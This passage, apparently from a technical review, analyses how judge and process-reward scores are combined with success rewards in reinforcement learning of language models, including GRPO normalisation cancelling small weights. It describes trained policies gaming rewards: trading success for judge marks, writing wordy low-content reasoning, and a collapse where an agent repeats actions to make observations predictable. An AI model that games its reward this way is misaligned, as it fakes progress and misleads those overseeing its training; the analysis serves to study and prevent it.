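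*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves more generally that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from step labels, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The main condition, called coverage, is that the data must include the moves of a good policy often enough to learn from.

Four things limit what this result means in practice:

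- A policy that never solves a problem may not produce the necessary moves at all, so coverage can fail exactly where designers most want step rewards.
- The polynomial factor can be large. If it were the square of the length, it would be 10,000 for an attempt of 100 steps.
- The proof concerns how much data an ideal learner needs, and GRPO may use the same data much less efficiently.
- The outcome in the proof is the sum of the step rewards. If a judge rewards clarity and the success reward doesn't depend on it, no number of final answers will teach a policy to be clear.

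Some practical evidence shows that outcome labels contain information about steps, including the answer-trained scorer of Uesato and colleagues. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a solution is right and rewards it only for the overall verdict. The model reasons before it answers, and reasoning that checks the steps accurately is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training makes accurate checking more common. *BioPRM* (2026), a paper on checking laboratory protocols, cites work by Yuan and others showing that a reward model with a particular mathematical form yields step rewards after training only on outcomes.

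Lucky answers weaken this argument. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write α for the probability that the policy reasons soundly and ε for the chance that flawed reasoning still hits the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the average success reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

For a problem with a numerical answer, the chance ε that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer might be 0.05. A policy that reasons soundly 60% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.62, nearly all of it from sound reasoning. For a yes-or-no question, ε is about 0.5, so the same policy gets 0.8, a quarter of it from lucky guesses. Checking the steps should therefore help most where answers are easy to guess.

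### Ways of putting step checks into the reward

The strongest weight on steps comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated word problems from diagrams that fix every quantity and how it depends on the others, so a program could compare each step of a solution with the correct one. They first trained small models of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Then they used GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, with the reward

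R = 0.2S + 0.8P

where P is the share of correct steps. Dividing by 0.2 gives S + 4P, so in the terms of the composite reward the weight is 4, more than ten times the largest judge weight that Jamwal and Bhat tried on Countdown. A solution with 90% of its steps right and a wrong answer earns 0.72. A right answer with no recognisable steps earns 0.2.

On problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in training, step checking raised the single-try success rate by 4 to 5%. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that the 0.2 and 0.8 mix gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning. A stricter reward, given only when the answer and every step were right, also did well.

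Such a heavy weight is much safer here than it would be with a judge. The program has the correct value of every quantity, and a solution with all its steps right also has the right answer, so the policy can't get the full step reward without solving the problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between checking steps with a program and predicting their quality with a model, which brings back the risk of gaming that answer checks had removed. The method suits problems with one correct set of steps. Countdown problems have many, and comparison with a stored solution would mark most of them wrong.

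The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Zhang, Neubig and Yue count a test solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer are right. Part of the gain may come from correct steps in solutions whose answers would have been right anyway.

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a judge only as a veto. An attempt earns 1 if its answer is right and the judge finds the reasoning sound, and 0 otherwise. They trained two base models with PPO and compared this reward with one based on the answer alone. The same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers in both cases. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks for these two rewards, a rule-based answer check, and a smaller judge with the veto.

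| Reward in training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, rule-based check | 35.04 | 39.07 |
| Answer only, GPT-OSS-120B | 37.12 | 43.15 |
| Answer and reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 34.40 | 42.20 |
| Answer and reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B | 41.70 | 47.07 |

The veto adds about 4 to 4.6 points when the large judge applies it. When the small judge applied it, both models did worse than when the large judge checked only the answers. The small judge may also have made more mistakes about the answers, so the drop may not be due to the veto alone. Across five judges, a judge's accuracy on Wang, Guo and colleagues' own test closely tracked how well the models trained with it performed.

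Even the large judge is far from reliable. On solutions in this test with a right answer but flawed reasoning, it gave the correct verdict only 45.92% of the time. This understates its accuracy, because the researchers had kept only solutions on which this judge contradicted itself over eight trials. A veto that misses many lucky answers can still help, because it keeps the policy from learning from the ones it catches.

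One exception is SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions from many subjects, where the veto lowered the larger model's score from 41.26 to 31.60. The drop may have little to do with the veto, because scores on this benchmark ranged from about 28 to 41 depending on the verifier, with no clear relation to the verifier's quality. But OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautioned that nobody knew how well the early results would carry over to subjects other than mathematics, and the SuperGPQA scores don't answer that question.

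Ye and colleagues use step scores to choose which attempts to train on, but base the reward only on the answer. Their method, PROF, generates more attempts than it needs and scores their steps with a process reward model. Among the attempts with a right answer, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among the wrong ones, it either picks at random or keeps those with the lowest step scores. It also keeps the numbers of right and wrong attempts as close to equal as possible.

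They compared this with ordinary GRPO and with a blended reward, which adds 0.8 times the average step score to the reward for the answer. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, answer only | Blended reward | PROF, wrong attempts at random | PROF, wrong attempts by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
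| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blended reward did 2 to 8 points worse than using no step scores, and its policies wrote longer and more repetitive solutions. The drop was largest for Llama, whose solutions differ most from those the process reward model had learned to score. Using the same scores for selection instead did better than GRPO in five of six cases.

Selection probably helps because it limits the damage a bad score can do. If PROF drops a sound solution, the policy misses one example. If it keeps a flawed solution with the right answer, the policy learns what it would have learned under GRPO. A wrong answer never earns a positive advantage, however good its steps look. The policy is still pushed somewhat toward steps that score well, but only among right answers. The thinking reward and the veto share this restriction, and both also improved on a reward for the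 answer alone. The blended reward lacks it, although its heavier weight may explain its poor result equally well.

PROF uses more computation per update because it generates attempts that it then discards. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it still outperformed GRPO when Ye and colleagues gave GRPO the same amount of computation. Selecting attempts at random, with the same balance of right and wrong ones, was only slightly better than GRPO, so most of the gain comes from the step scores.

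Ye and colleagues also had another language model, Claude, look for flaws in solutions with right answers. It found flaws in 26% of them before reinforcement learning, 8% after ordinary GRPO and 6% after PROF. The 26% figure comes from a different set of problems, so it is only roughly comparable to the other two. But the results suggest that training on final answers alone had already removed most of the flawed reasoning that step scores are supposed to fix.

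## How small must the judge's weight be for success to come first?

With the reward R = S + wJ, designers usually want a failed attempt with excellent reasoning to earn less than a successful attempt with terrible reasoning. Simple algebra gives the upper limit on w that ensures this. But the limit applies only to comparisons between single attempts, so a policy trained with a w below the limit can still give up some of its success rate for higher scores from the judge.

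### Why the judge gets the smaller weight

A judge's scores are noisy. In a test with a simulated lander, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two language models score descriptions of landing attempts one at a time and also rank them against each other. The stronger model was better at ranking than the weaker one but worse at scoring. It mostly used the ends of its scale, giving 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs it scored were ties, compared with only 2.7% of the pairs it ranked.

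Judges can also be too lenient. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters to score reasoning against a detailed rubric during training. The model gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. When nearly every attempt gets the same score, the score does little to distinguish them.

Judges seem to be more reliable when asked simple questions. *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using a judge to check whether the reasoning was coherent, agreed with the facts and led to the answer given. The model scored 2.1 to 4.4 points higher on three benchmarks when trained on yes-or-no marks than when trained on marks from a continuous scale. Shu and colleagues suggest that a judge can't consistently tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8.

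A judge is most useful for comparing attempts that the verifier scores the same, and breaking these ties doesn't require a large weight. For example, *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) uses a judge on problems with several correct solutions to pick the best one, based on the accuracy of the steps, their logical order, the notation and the efficiency.

### The ordering condition

Let V be the part of the reward that doesn't come from the judge. In the basic recipe V is just S, but many designers add small terms for format or length. The worst possible success combines the lowest V of any success with the judge's lowest score. The best possible failure combines the highest V of any failure with the judge's highest score. The success earns more if

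w × (highest J − lowest J) < lowest V of a success − highest V of a failure

When V = S, the right-hand side is 1, so a judge that scores from 0 to 1 needs a weight below 1, and a judge that scores from −1 to 1 needs a weight below 0.5. Only the width of the scale matters, because adding a constant to every score raises the reward of every attempt equally.

Jamwal and Bhat apply this condition to Countdown in *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*, the Stanford project with the question-and-answer format. Their V is S plus three small terms:

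- 0.1 for the right format
- a penalty of up to 0.1 for more than five question-and-answer pairs
- a penalty of up to 0.1 for malformed pairs

A well-formatted success with both full penalties has V = 1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. The best failure has V = 0.1. Since the judge's scores run from −1 to 1, the condition is

0.9 − w > 0.1 + w

which gives w < 0.4.

The figure of 0.9 leaves out right answers that miss the format bonus, whose V can be as low as 0.8. But a right answer without valid pairs gets a judge score of 0 instead of −1, so it still earns at least 0.8, while the best failure earns less than 0.5.

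### Results at four weights

Jamwal and Bhat trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 steps at each weight. They evaluated it on 50 Countdown puzzles and the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table also gives the total reward of the worst well-formatted success and the best failure at each weight.

| w | Worst success | Best failure | Countdown, one try | GSM8K, one try | GSM8K, 16 tries |
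|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 59.90% | 41.50% | 76.95% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 61.80% | 40.81% | 78.54% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 60.10% | 42.11% | 77.79% |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 62.30% | 42.57% | 78.17% |

The largest weight had the highest single-attempt accuracy on both tasks, but the gains were only 2.4 points on Countdown and about one point on GSM8K, with one training run per weight. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.1 did slightly worse than no judge at all. The format made a much bigger difference. Models trained to reason in free-form text solved 48.63% of the Countdown puzzles, 11 points less than models trained with the question-and-answer format and no judge.

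The larger weights may also make a policy's answers less varied. On Countdown, the policy trained with w = 0.35 lost the most variety, and the policies trained with lower weights were the most likely to solve a puzzle at least once in many tries.

Jamwal and Bhat take the absence of reward hacking as confirmation of their limit. However, all four weights are below 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show what happens above that value. They report that a heavier judge weight in an early version encouraged wordy pairs with little content. They fixed this by adding both the limit and the penalties for length and malformed pairs, so it is unclear which change helped.

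### Trading success for marks

Suppose a judge scores from 0 to 1 and w is 0.3, far below the limit of 1. A messy policy solves 80% of problems and gets an average judge score of 0.4. A tidy policy solves 74% and gets 0.8. Their average rewards are

messy: 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.92

tidy: 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.98

Training on this reward favours the tidy policy, although every success still earns more than every failure.

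For example, suppose the messy policy solves 80 out of 100 problems, and the tidy policy solves all but six of those 80. On each of those six, the reward falls from 1.12 to 0.24, a total loss of 5.28. On the other 94 problems, the reward rises by 0.12 because the judge's score is higher, a total gain of 11.28. The ordering condition ensures that losing a success lowers the reward on that problem, but it doesn't stop small gains on many other problems from outweighing the loss.

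A policy can raise its average reward by giving up some success whenever the loss in success rate is smaller than w times the gain in average judge score. If judge scores range from 0 to 1 and w = 0.3, higher judge scores can offset a loss of up to 30 percentage points in success rate. Ruling out any such loss above one point requires a weight of 0.01 or less, and no positive weight rules out every loss.

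Designers can put success first without choosing a weight by ranking the attempts. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, then sorts the correct ones into bands by length, with shorter answers first. A reward model ranks the answers within each band. But the training algorithm needs numbers, and converting ranks into numbers again sets how much a higher rank among the successes is worth relative to success itself. If four attempts earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points by rank, moving from second to first place among the successes gains one point, which is also the difference between the worst success and the best failure.

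### Paying the judge's score only on success

Another option is to pay the judge's score only if the attempt succeeds:

R = S × (1 + wJ)

Apart from a constant factor, the thinking reward of Zhang, Li and colleagues has this form with w = 0.25. If the successful attempts of each policy get the same average scores as before, the rewards at w = 0.3 are

messy: 0.80 × 1.12 = 0.896

tidy: 0.74 × 1.24 = 0.918

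The tidy policy still earns more, though by a smaller margin. Every success is now worth between 1 and 1.3, so higher judge scores can offset the loss of at most 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of a policy's successes.

This restriction matters most on hard problems. Suppose the messy policy solves only 10% of them and the tidy policy solves none, with the same judge scores as before. Under the plain sum, the messy policy gets 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22 and the tidy one gets 0.24, so the policy that solves nothing gets the higher reward. If the judge's score counts only on success, the tidy policy gets zero.

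### When a policy faces this trade

The text of a Countdown attempt determines whether it passes. The ordering condition therefore guarantees that the highest-reward attempt at any solvable puzzle succeeds, and that attempt is probably also clearly explained. A policy that could always write this attempt would gain no reward by giving up success for tidiness.

Real policies usually can't do this because they must commit to a way of working before they know the outcome. A model may try dozens of combinations in a messy search, or develop a few of them carefully. The careful approach may read better but find the solution less often. Models that use search engines and robots that handle objects face further uncertainty, since the same action can succeed one time and fail the next.

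Training can also trade some success for a higher judge score when every outcome is certain, because the model uses the same parameters for many prompts. It might make the model's explanations shorter and neater on every problem, including the few where the model needed the extra working. A much larger model, or one trained longer, might learn to adapt its style to the problem.

Often there is no tradeoff between the two rewards, because clearer reasoning also leads to more correct answers or at least does no harm. A higher weight on the judge's score is then less risky. A designer therefore needs to know how the judge's score and the success rate change together during training, which the ordering condition doesn't show.

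### Weighted sums in practice

*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to call software tools with the right parameters. The models receive a binary reward for an exactly correct call in the right format. Two other terms reward the reasoning. One measures how much the reasoning helps a separate student model make the right call. The other mainly checks whether the reasoning identifies what each parameter requires and how to convert the user's words into a valid value.

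Cheng and colleagues multiply the binary reward by 3 to keep the two reasoning terms from dominating. Between attempts at the same prompt, each reasoning term can differ by at most 1, the first because the student's usual success rate is fixed. Together they can shift the reward by at most 2, so a success, which adds 3, always earns more than a failure. Without the multiplier, a success would add only 1, and some failures could earn more than some successes.

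On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool calls, three of four models scored higher with the full reward than with the binary reward alone. Llama3.2-3B improved from 64.3% to 72.2%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.5 points and Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.0, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost 2.3 points. All four used the same weight, so satisfying the condition evidently doesn't guarantee that the extra terms help.

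### Products and the judge's veto

Shu and colleagues multiply three scores: one for a correct answer, one for the judge's opinion of the reasoning, and one for deciding correctly whether the question needs long reasoning. The product makes up 90% of the reward, and format accounts for the rest. A wrong answer earns nothing from the product, however highly the judge rates its reasoning.

Multiplying the success reward S by the judge's score J gives the judge a lot of power over successes, though it is sometimes seen as the cautious choice. A correct answer whose reasoning scores zero earns no more than a wrong answer. Under this reward, the messy policy earns 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the tidy one earns 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.59. The tidy policy would still earn more than the messy one if its success rate fell from 74% to 41%.

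Even so, the product did well in the experiments with images. The table gives the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark and a logic benchmark.

| Reward in training | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| Product of the three scores | 49.4 | 63.8 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that multiplying the scores works better than adding them, but the sum they tested is a weak baseline because it gives each score a weight of one third. A wrong answer with full marks for everything else gets 2/3, while a correct answer with no other marks gets 1/3. This violates the ordering condition by a wide margin, and the sum did slightly worse than rewarding the answer alone. A sum with a small judge weight might have done much better.

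### TruthRL's three tests

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adding a reasoning score to the same outcome reward. They trained Llama3.1-8B to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. The outcome reward, r, was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives percentages on CRAG, the benchmark they also used for training.

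| Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted model) | 48.8 | 43.5 | 50.2 |
| r | 56.6 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| r × (1 + J) | 56.4 | 19.4 | 54.7 |
| r + λJ | 55.2 | 19.1 | 59.1 |
| r × J if correct, otherwise r | 54.9 | 19.3 | 55.1 |

None of the three additions improved the share of correct answers. Only the sum raised the reasoning score, by 2.5 points, while the share of correct answers fell by 1.4 points. That is the trade described above, although differences this small could be due to chance.

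When r is −1, multiplying it by 1 + J makes the penalty larger for good reasoning. A wrong answer gets −2 with perfect reasoning and −1 with worthless reasoning, so the policy gets more reward by reasoning badly on questions it usually gets wrong. This may be why the reasoning score was lower than with the outcome reward alone. Shu and colleagues avoid this flaw by keeping their scores at zero or above.

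In the last version, a correct answer with a reasoning score of zero earns 0, the same as "I don't know". If its reasoning is likely to score low, the policy has little incentive to risk an answer.

The outcome reward alone had already raised the reasoning score from 50.2 to 56.6. Before training, reasoning scores averaged 92 for correct answers, 12.1 for wrong answers and 0 for admissions of uncertainty. If those averages had stayed the same, the new mix of answers would have raised the overall score to about 54.4. So more correct answers and fewer wrong ones can explain roughly two thirds of the improvement. When a judge's score follows correctness this closely, it adds little to the verifier.

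### Using the judge only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* uses a process reward model's step scores only for prompts on which every attempt fails. For those prompts, it assigns credit step by step, much as *DeepSeekMath* did. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses ordinary GRPO.

The gate made a large difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. These are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks.

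| Reward in training | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one score per attempt | 26.7 | 10.0 |
| Separate credit for each step (VeriGate's method) | 27.8 | 21.7 |

Ordinary GRPO, which uses only the verifier, averaged 24.8. Both kinds of step reward scored below that without the gate and above it with the gate. Over two thirds of VeriGate's 3-point gain comes from a single benchmark, AMC. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points.

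A gate removes the need to choose w for mixed groups, since no failure in them can outrank a success. But the process reward model may still determine many of the updates, because in some groups every attempt fails. Before training, the smaller model had no correct attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, and on 82.9% in a harder collection called DAPO-MATH. Even on a problem that a policy solves 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Updates from these groups change the same parameters that the model uses on every other problem, so training could still trade success for marks, though the gate limits this.

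### Multiplying by a measured benefit

Han and colleagues check whether well-rated reasoning is actually useful. They train one model, the planner, to write only the reasoning. A second model, the executor, doesn't change during training and uses the reasoning to write a program. The planner's reward is

R = 0.5S + 0.5 × J × u

where S is 1 if the program passes its tests. The benefit u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, which the researchers estimate from three tries each way.

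Reasoning that makes no difference to the executor earns no bonus, however good it looks, so giving up some success for a higher judge's score is less attractive. Suppose the executor succeeds 60% of the time without help. The messy planner raises this to 80% and earns 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.44. The tidy planner raises it to 74% and earns 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.426, so this time the messy planner is ahead. But if the unaided success rate is 50%, the tidy planner wins with 0.466 against 0.460.

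The judge in the main experiment was a reward model trained on 6,000 groups of reasoning texts. Each group had one good text and several versions with planted errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing case. Han and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the reward. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved, with Qwen2.5-7B as planner and executor.

| Reward in training | Solved (%) |
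|---|---|
| Test results only | 52.28 |
| Test results, plus trained scorer | 51.55 |
| Test results, plus trained scorer × benefit | 54.89 |
| Test results, plus generic judge × benefit | 51.54 |
| Trained scorer × benefit, without test results | 52.69 |

The generic judge gave full marks to 95.5% of samples. With J almost always at 1, the bonus was effectively u, and the planner did no better than with test results alone. The trained scorer didn't help on its own either. The planner improved only when Han and colleagues combined the scorer, the measured benefit and the test results.

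Some of these differences are probably noise. Using five tries instead of three to estimate the benefit lowered the result from 54.89% to 53.18%, although a more precise estimate should be at least as useful. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tries smooths away useful contrasts, but it is equally plausible that results vary by a point or two between runs. The full reward's advantage over test results alone is better supported, because it is an average over three runs and also appears with two other models.

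### An extra term that can't pay for wrong answers

To give a policy a reason to admit doubt, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

R = S − (q − S)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far stated confidence is from the outcome. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

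It seems possible to exploit this reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, since that avoids any penalty. But Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer is correct with probability p, its average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which earns p². Because p² increases with p, a model that states its confidence accurately earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is less than any answer that could be right earns when the model states its confidence accurately.

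The size of the extra term matters here too. With a weight w on the Brier score, an answer with probability p of being correct and an accurately stated confidence earns p − wp(1 − p) on average. This always increases with p only if w is at most 1. At w = 2, an answer with a 25% chance of being correct earns 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer. A logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, causes the same problem even at a weight of 1, where an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns about −0.23.

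The Brier score compares the model's confidence with the verifier's result, so the policy can't improve it independently of how often it is right. In contrast, a policy can raise the judge's score J without changing its success rate p.

But the proof concerns the choice of an answer to one question. Across many questions, a model that states its confidence accurately earns the average of p², which can favour a lower success rate. For example, a model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest averages 0.5, while a model with a 60% chance of being right on every question averages 0.36.

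## Why can a small judge weight still steer the training?

The limits on w worked out so far apply to the reward, but GRPO trains on advantages. When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels w, so the judge has as much influence at a weight of 0.01 as at 0.1.

### How the weight cancels

In an all-fail group, S is 0 for every attempt, so each reward is just wJ. The mean reward is w times the mean score, and the standard deviation of the rewards is w times the standard deviation of the scores. The advantage of attempt i is therefore

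Aᵢ = (wJᵢ − w × mean J) / (w × std J) = (Jᵢ − mean J) / std J

Suppose that all eight attempts at a problem fail, and the judge gives four of them 0.2 and the other four 0.6.

| w | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 and 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −1 and +1 |

These are the same advantages that four failures and four successes would get from the success reward alone. (Most code adds a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. To halve the advantages here, w would have to be 0.000005.)

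The division also cancels the size of the gap between the judge's scores. If seven failures score 0.9 and one scores 0.8, their advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. The advantages would be the same if the lowest score were 0.89. Judges are noisy, so a random difference of 0.01 can affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

When some attempts succeed and others fail, the size of w matters again. Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, and the judge gives 0.2 to half of the successes and half of the failures, and 0.6 to the rest. At w = 0.1, the successes get advantages of 0.96 and 1.04, and the failures get −1.04 and −0.96. The judge's scores shift each advantage by only about 0.04, and at w = 0.01 by about 0.004. Even with a single success, the success reward outweighs the judge's. If one of the better-rated attempts had succeeded and the other seven had failed, then at w =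 0.1 the success would get +2.64 and the failures −0.31 or −0.43, so training would make every failure less likely.

The ordering condition from the previous section doesn't help here, because it compares successes with failures and an all-fail group has no successes.

### How often groups are uniform

If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. At a 95% success rate, all eight succeed with the same probability.

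Bay and Yearick applied this calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of the model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 tries per problem. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be all-fail or all-success. Groups of 64 would lower this to 17%, but the model had either always or never solved 11% of the problems. These uniform groups, which have no effect on the policy with a plain success reward, produce full-sized updates with a judge.

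Those updates can be larger than the ones from finding a solution. Bay and Yearick prove that when k of G attempts succeed, the size of GRPO's update is √(k(G − k))/G, multiplied by a factor for how much the successes and failures differ as texts. One success in eight gives 0.33. An all-fail group that the judge splits evenly gives 0.5, because the formula depends only on how the rewards divide the group. On a problem with a 5% success rate, about 74% of the total update size would then come from groups without a single success. (This assumes that the judge always splits such groups evenly and that the texts differ equally in every case.)

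### Ranking failures and ranking successes

The weight cancels in all-success groups too, since adding 1 to every reward changes neither the differences between rewards nor their standard deviation. This does less harm than in all-fail groups, where training makes one kind of failure more likely. Every attempt in an all-success group has solved the problem, so training makes one kind of solution more likely at the expense of another.

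The two cases also develop differently during training. If the judge's reward lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 95% to 80%, the share of all-success groups falls from 66% to 17%. The other groups contain failures, whose strongly negative advantages push the success rate back up. If the judge's reward lowers the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 2%, the share of all-fail groups rises from 66% to 85%, so the judge's influence grows and successes become even rarer.

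Counting the judge's score only when an attempt succeeds, as in R = S(1 + wJ), removes the more dangerous case, because every reward in an all-fail group is then zero. Training on easy problems can still do harm, because habits learned from full-sized updates there may carry over to hard problems.

The judge's influence over failures can help if its ranking separates promising attempts from hopeless ones, since this may lead the policy towards its first success. *VeriGate* got its gains by using step scores in all-fail groups. The danger is that, in these groups, a designer who chooses w = 0.01 to be careful gets the same update as one who chooses w = 1.

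### The dark room

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested what this cancellation does in practice across 74 training configurations and registered predictions for them before the runs finished. The extra reward came from a rule, not a judge. In the main experiments, language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters had up to 50 steps to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, the model also had to predict a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program compared the prediction with the next observation and gave the model an extra reward of 0.1 times the *change* in accuracy since the previous step.

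This reward looks very safe because the changes telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so they add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, while the reward for success is 10. The shaping theorem doesn't apply, though, because the potential depends on the policy's own predictions. Dividing everything by 10 to match the recipe S + wJ gives a weight w of 0.01. Wang also tried weights of 0.03 and 0.01 before rescaling, which correspond to w = 0.003 and 0.001.

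| Weight of the prediction reward | Advantages reached about | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |

These runs used the 4-billion-parameter model, which reached a 49.5% success rate without the prediction reward. At a weight of 0.1, its success rate rose to 34.4%, then began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Training also collapsed with the other two model sizes and with groups of 8 and 16 attempts instead of 4.

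The collapsed policies had learned to make their surroundings predictable. Wang replayed one of the smallest models and found that it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time and predicted the result perfectly. It also made far fewer invalid moves than the healthy model, so it would have looked well behaved on most measures other than success. The study is named after an old objection to the theory that brains minimise surprise, which is that an animal could do this best by staying in a dark room.

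As successes became rarer, more groups consisted only of failures, and the prediction reward determined more of the updates. In one run, the share of all-fail groups rose from about half to all of them. After that, there was no success reward to correct the policy. Wang trained a collapsed policy for another 50 steps without the division, and it never succeeded at a task again. Gradually reducing the weight to zero helped only if it reached zero before the decline began.

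The following changes show that the division was the cause. The first results column averages the last six checks during training, each with 32 attempts. The second column comes from 140 games played after training.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Last checks | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| The same, without all-fail groups | 39.6% | 40.7% |
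| The same, with each reward normalised separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| The same, without the division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing the division restored the baseline performance but didn't make the prediction reward useful, since the model did at least as well without it.

Wang then gave the same prediction reward to other algorithms, and three of them didn't collapse. PPO ended at 37.5%. RLOO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, reached 40.6%, compared with 44.8% without the prediction reward. REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch of problems, reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without it. GiGPO, which compares individual steps as well as whole attempts but still divides by a group's standard deviation, fell to zero.

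### How far the result applies to judges

A judge is probably less dangerous than this prediction reward. The policy could earn a perfect prediction score without doing anything interesting, because it controlled both the prediction and much of what happened next. A judge that reads the reasoning at least scores something related to the task.

The training code also made the amplification unusually strong. It treated each step as a separate sample and normalised up to 200 step rewards together, which allows advantages of up to about 14. The limit is 1.5 with one reward per attempt and groups of four. All the main comparisons used one family of models, one type of prediction reward and a quarter of the usual amount of training. Most of the runs that isolate the cause had only one random seed, so the smaller differences between them mean little, but the falls to zero are too large and consistent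 to be chance.

In one of Wang's comparisons, random numbers with the same variance replaced the prediction reward, and success fell to 23.4% but never to zero. Amplified noise can therefore seriously harm training, but the complete collapse seems to require a score that the policy can learn to raise. A judge's score contains both noise and a part that the policy can learn to raise.

The baseline also included a small reward term, a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and in all-fail groups GRPO amplified it just as it amplified the prediction reward. The baseline never collapsed, presumably because avoiding invalid actions is compatible with solving the task. So the effect of the cancellation depends a great deal on what the small reward favours.

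### The same algebra with a capped bonus

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for a bonus that seems even better protected. They train small models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. Instead, the model answers each problem eight times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. An attempt gets +1 if it gives that answer and −1 if it doesn't. Attempts that give it also get a bonus between −0.05 and +0.05, based on the model's confidence or on how its uncertainty varied along the text.

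The lowest reward for agreeing is 0.95, so the bonus can never reverse the order. But when all eight attempts agree, Gwak and Ritter show that the advantage is

Aᵢ = (bᵢ − mean b) / (std b + ε/λ)

where b is the bonus before weighting, λ is its weight of 0.1, and ε is the constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero. Unless the bonuses are almost identical, ε/λ is negligible and λ has no effect. When some attempts disagree, the ±1 rewards contribute to the standard deviation, so λ generally doesn't cancel.

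This method uses a vote among the attempts as its verifier, so it treats a unanimous group as an all-success group, even though all eight attempts may agree on a wrong answer. Ranking successes is safe only to the extent that the vote is right.

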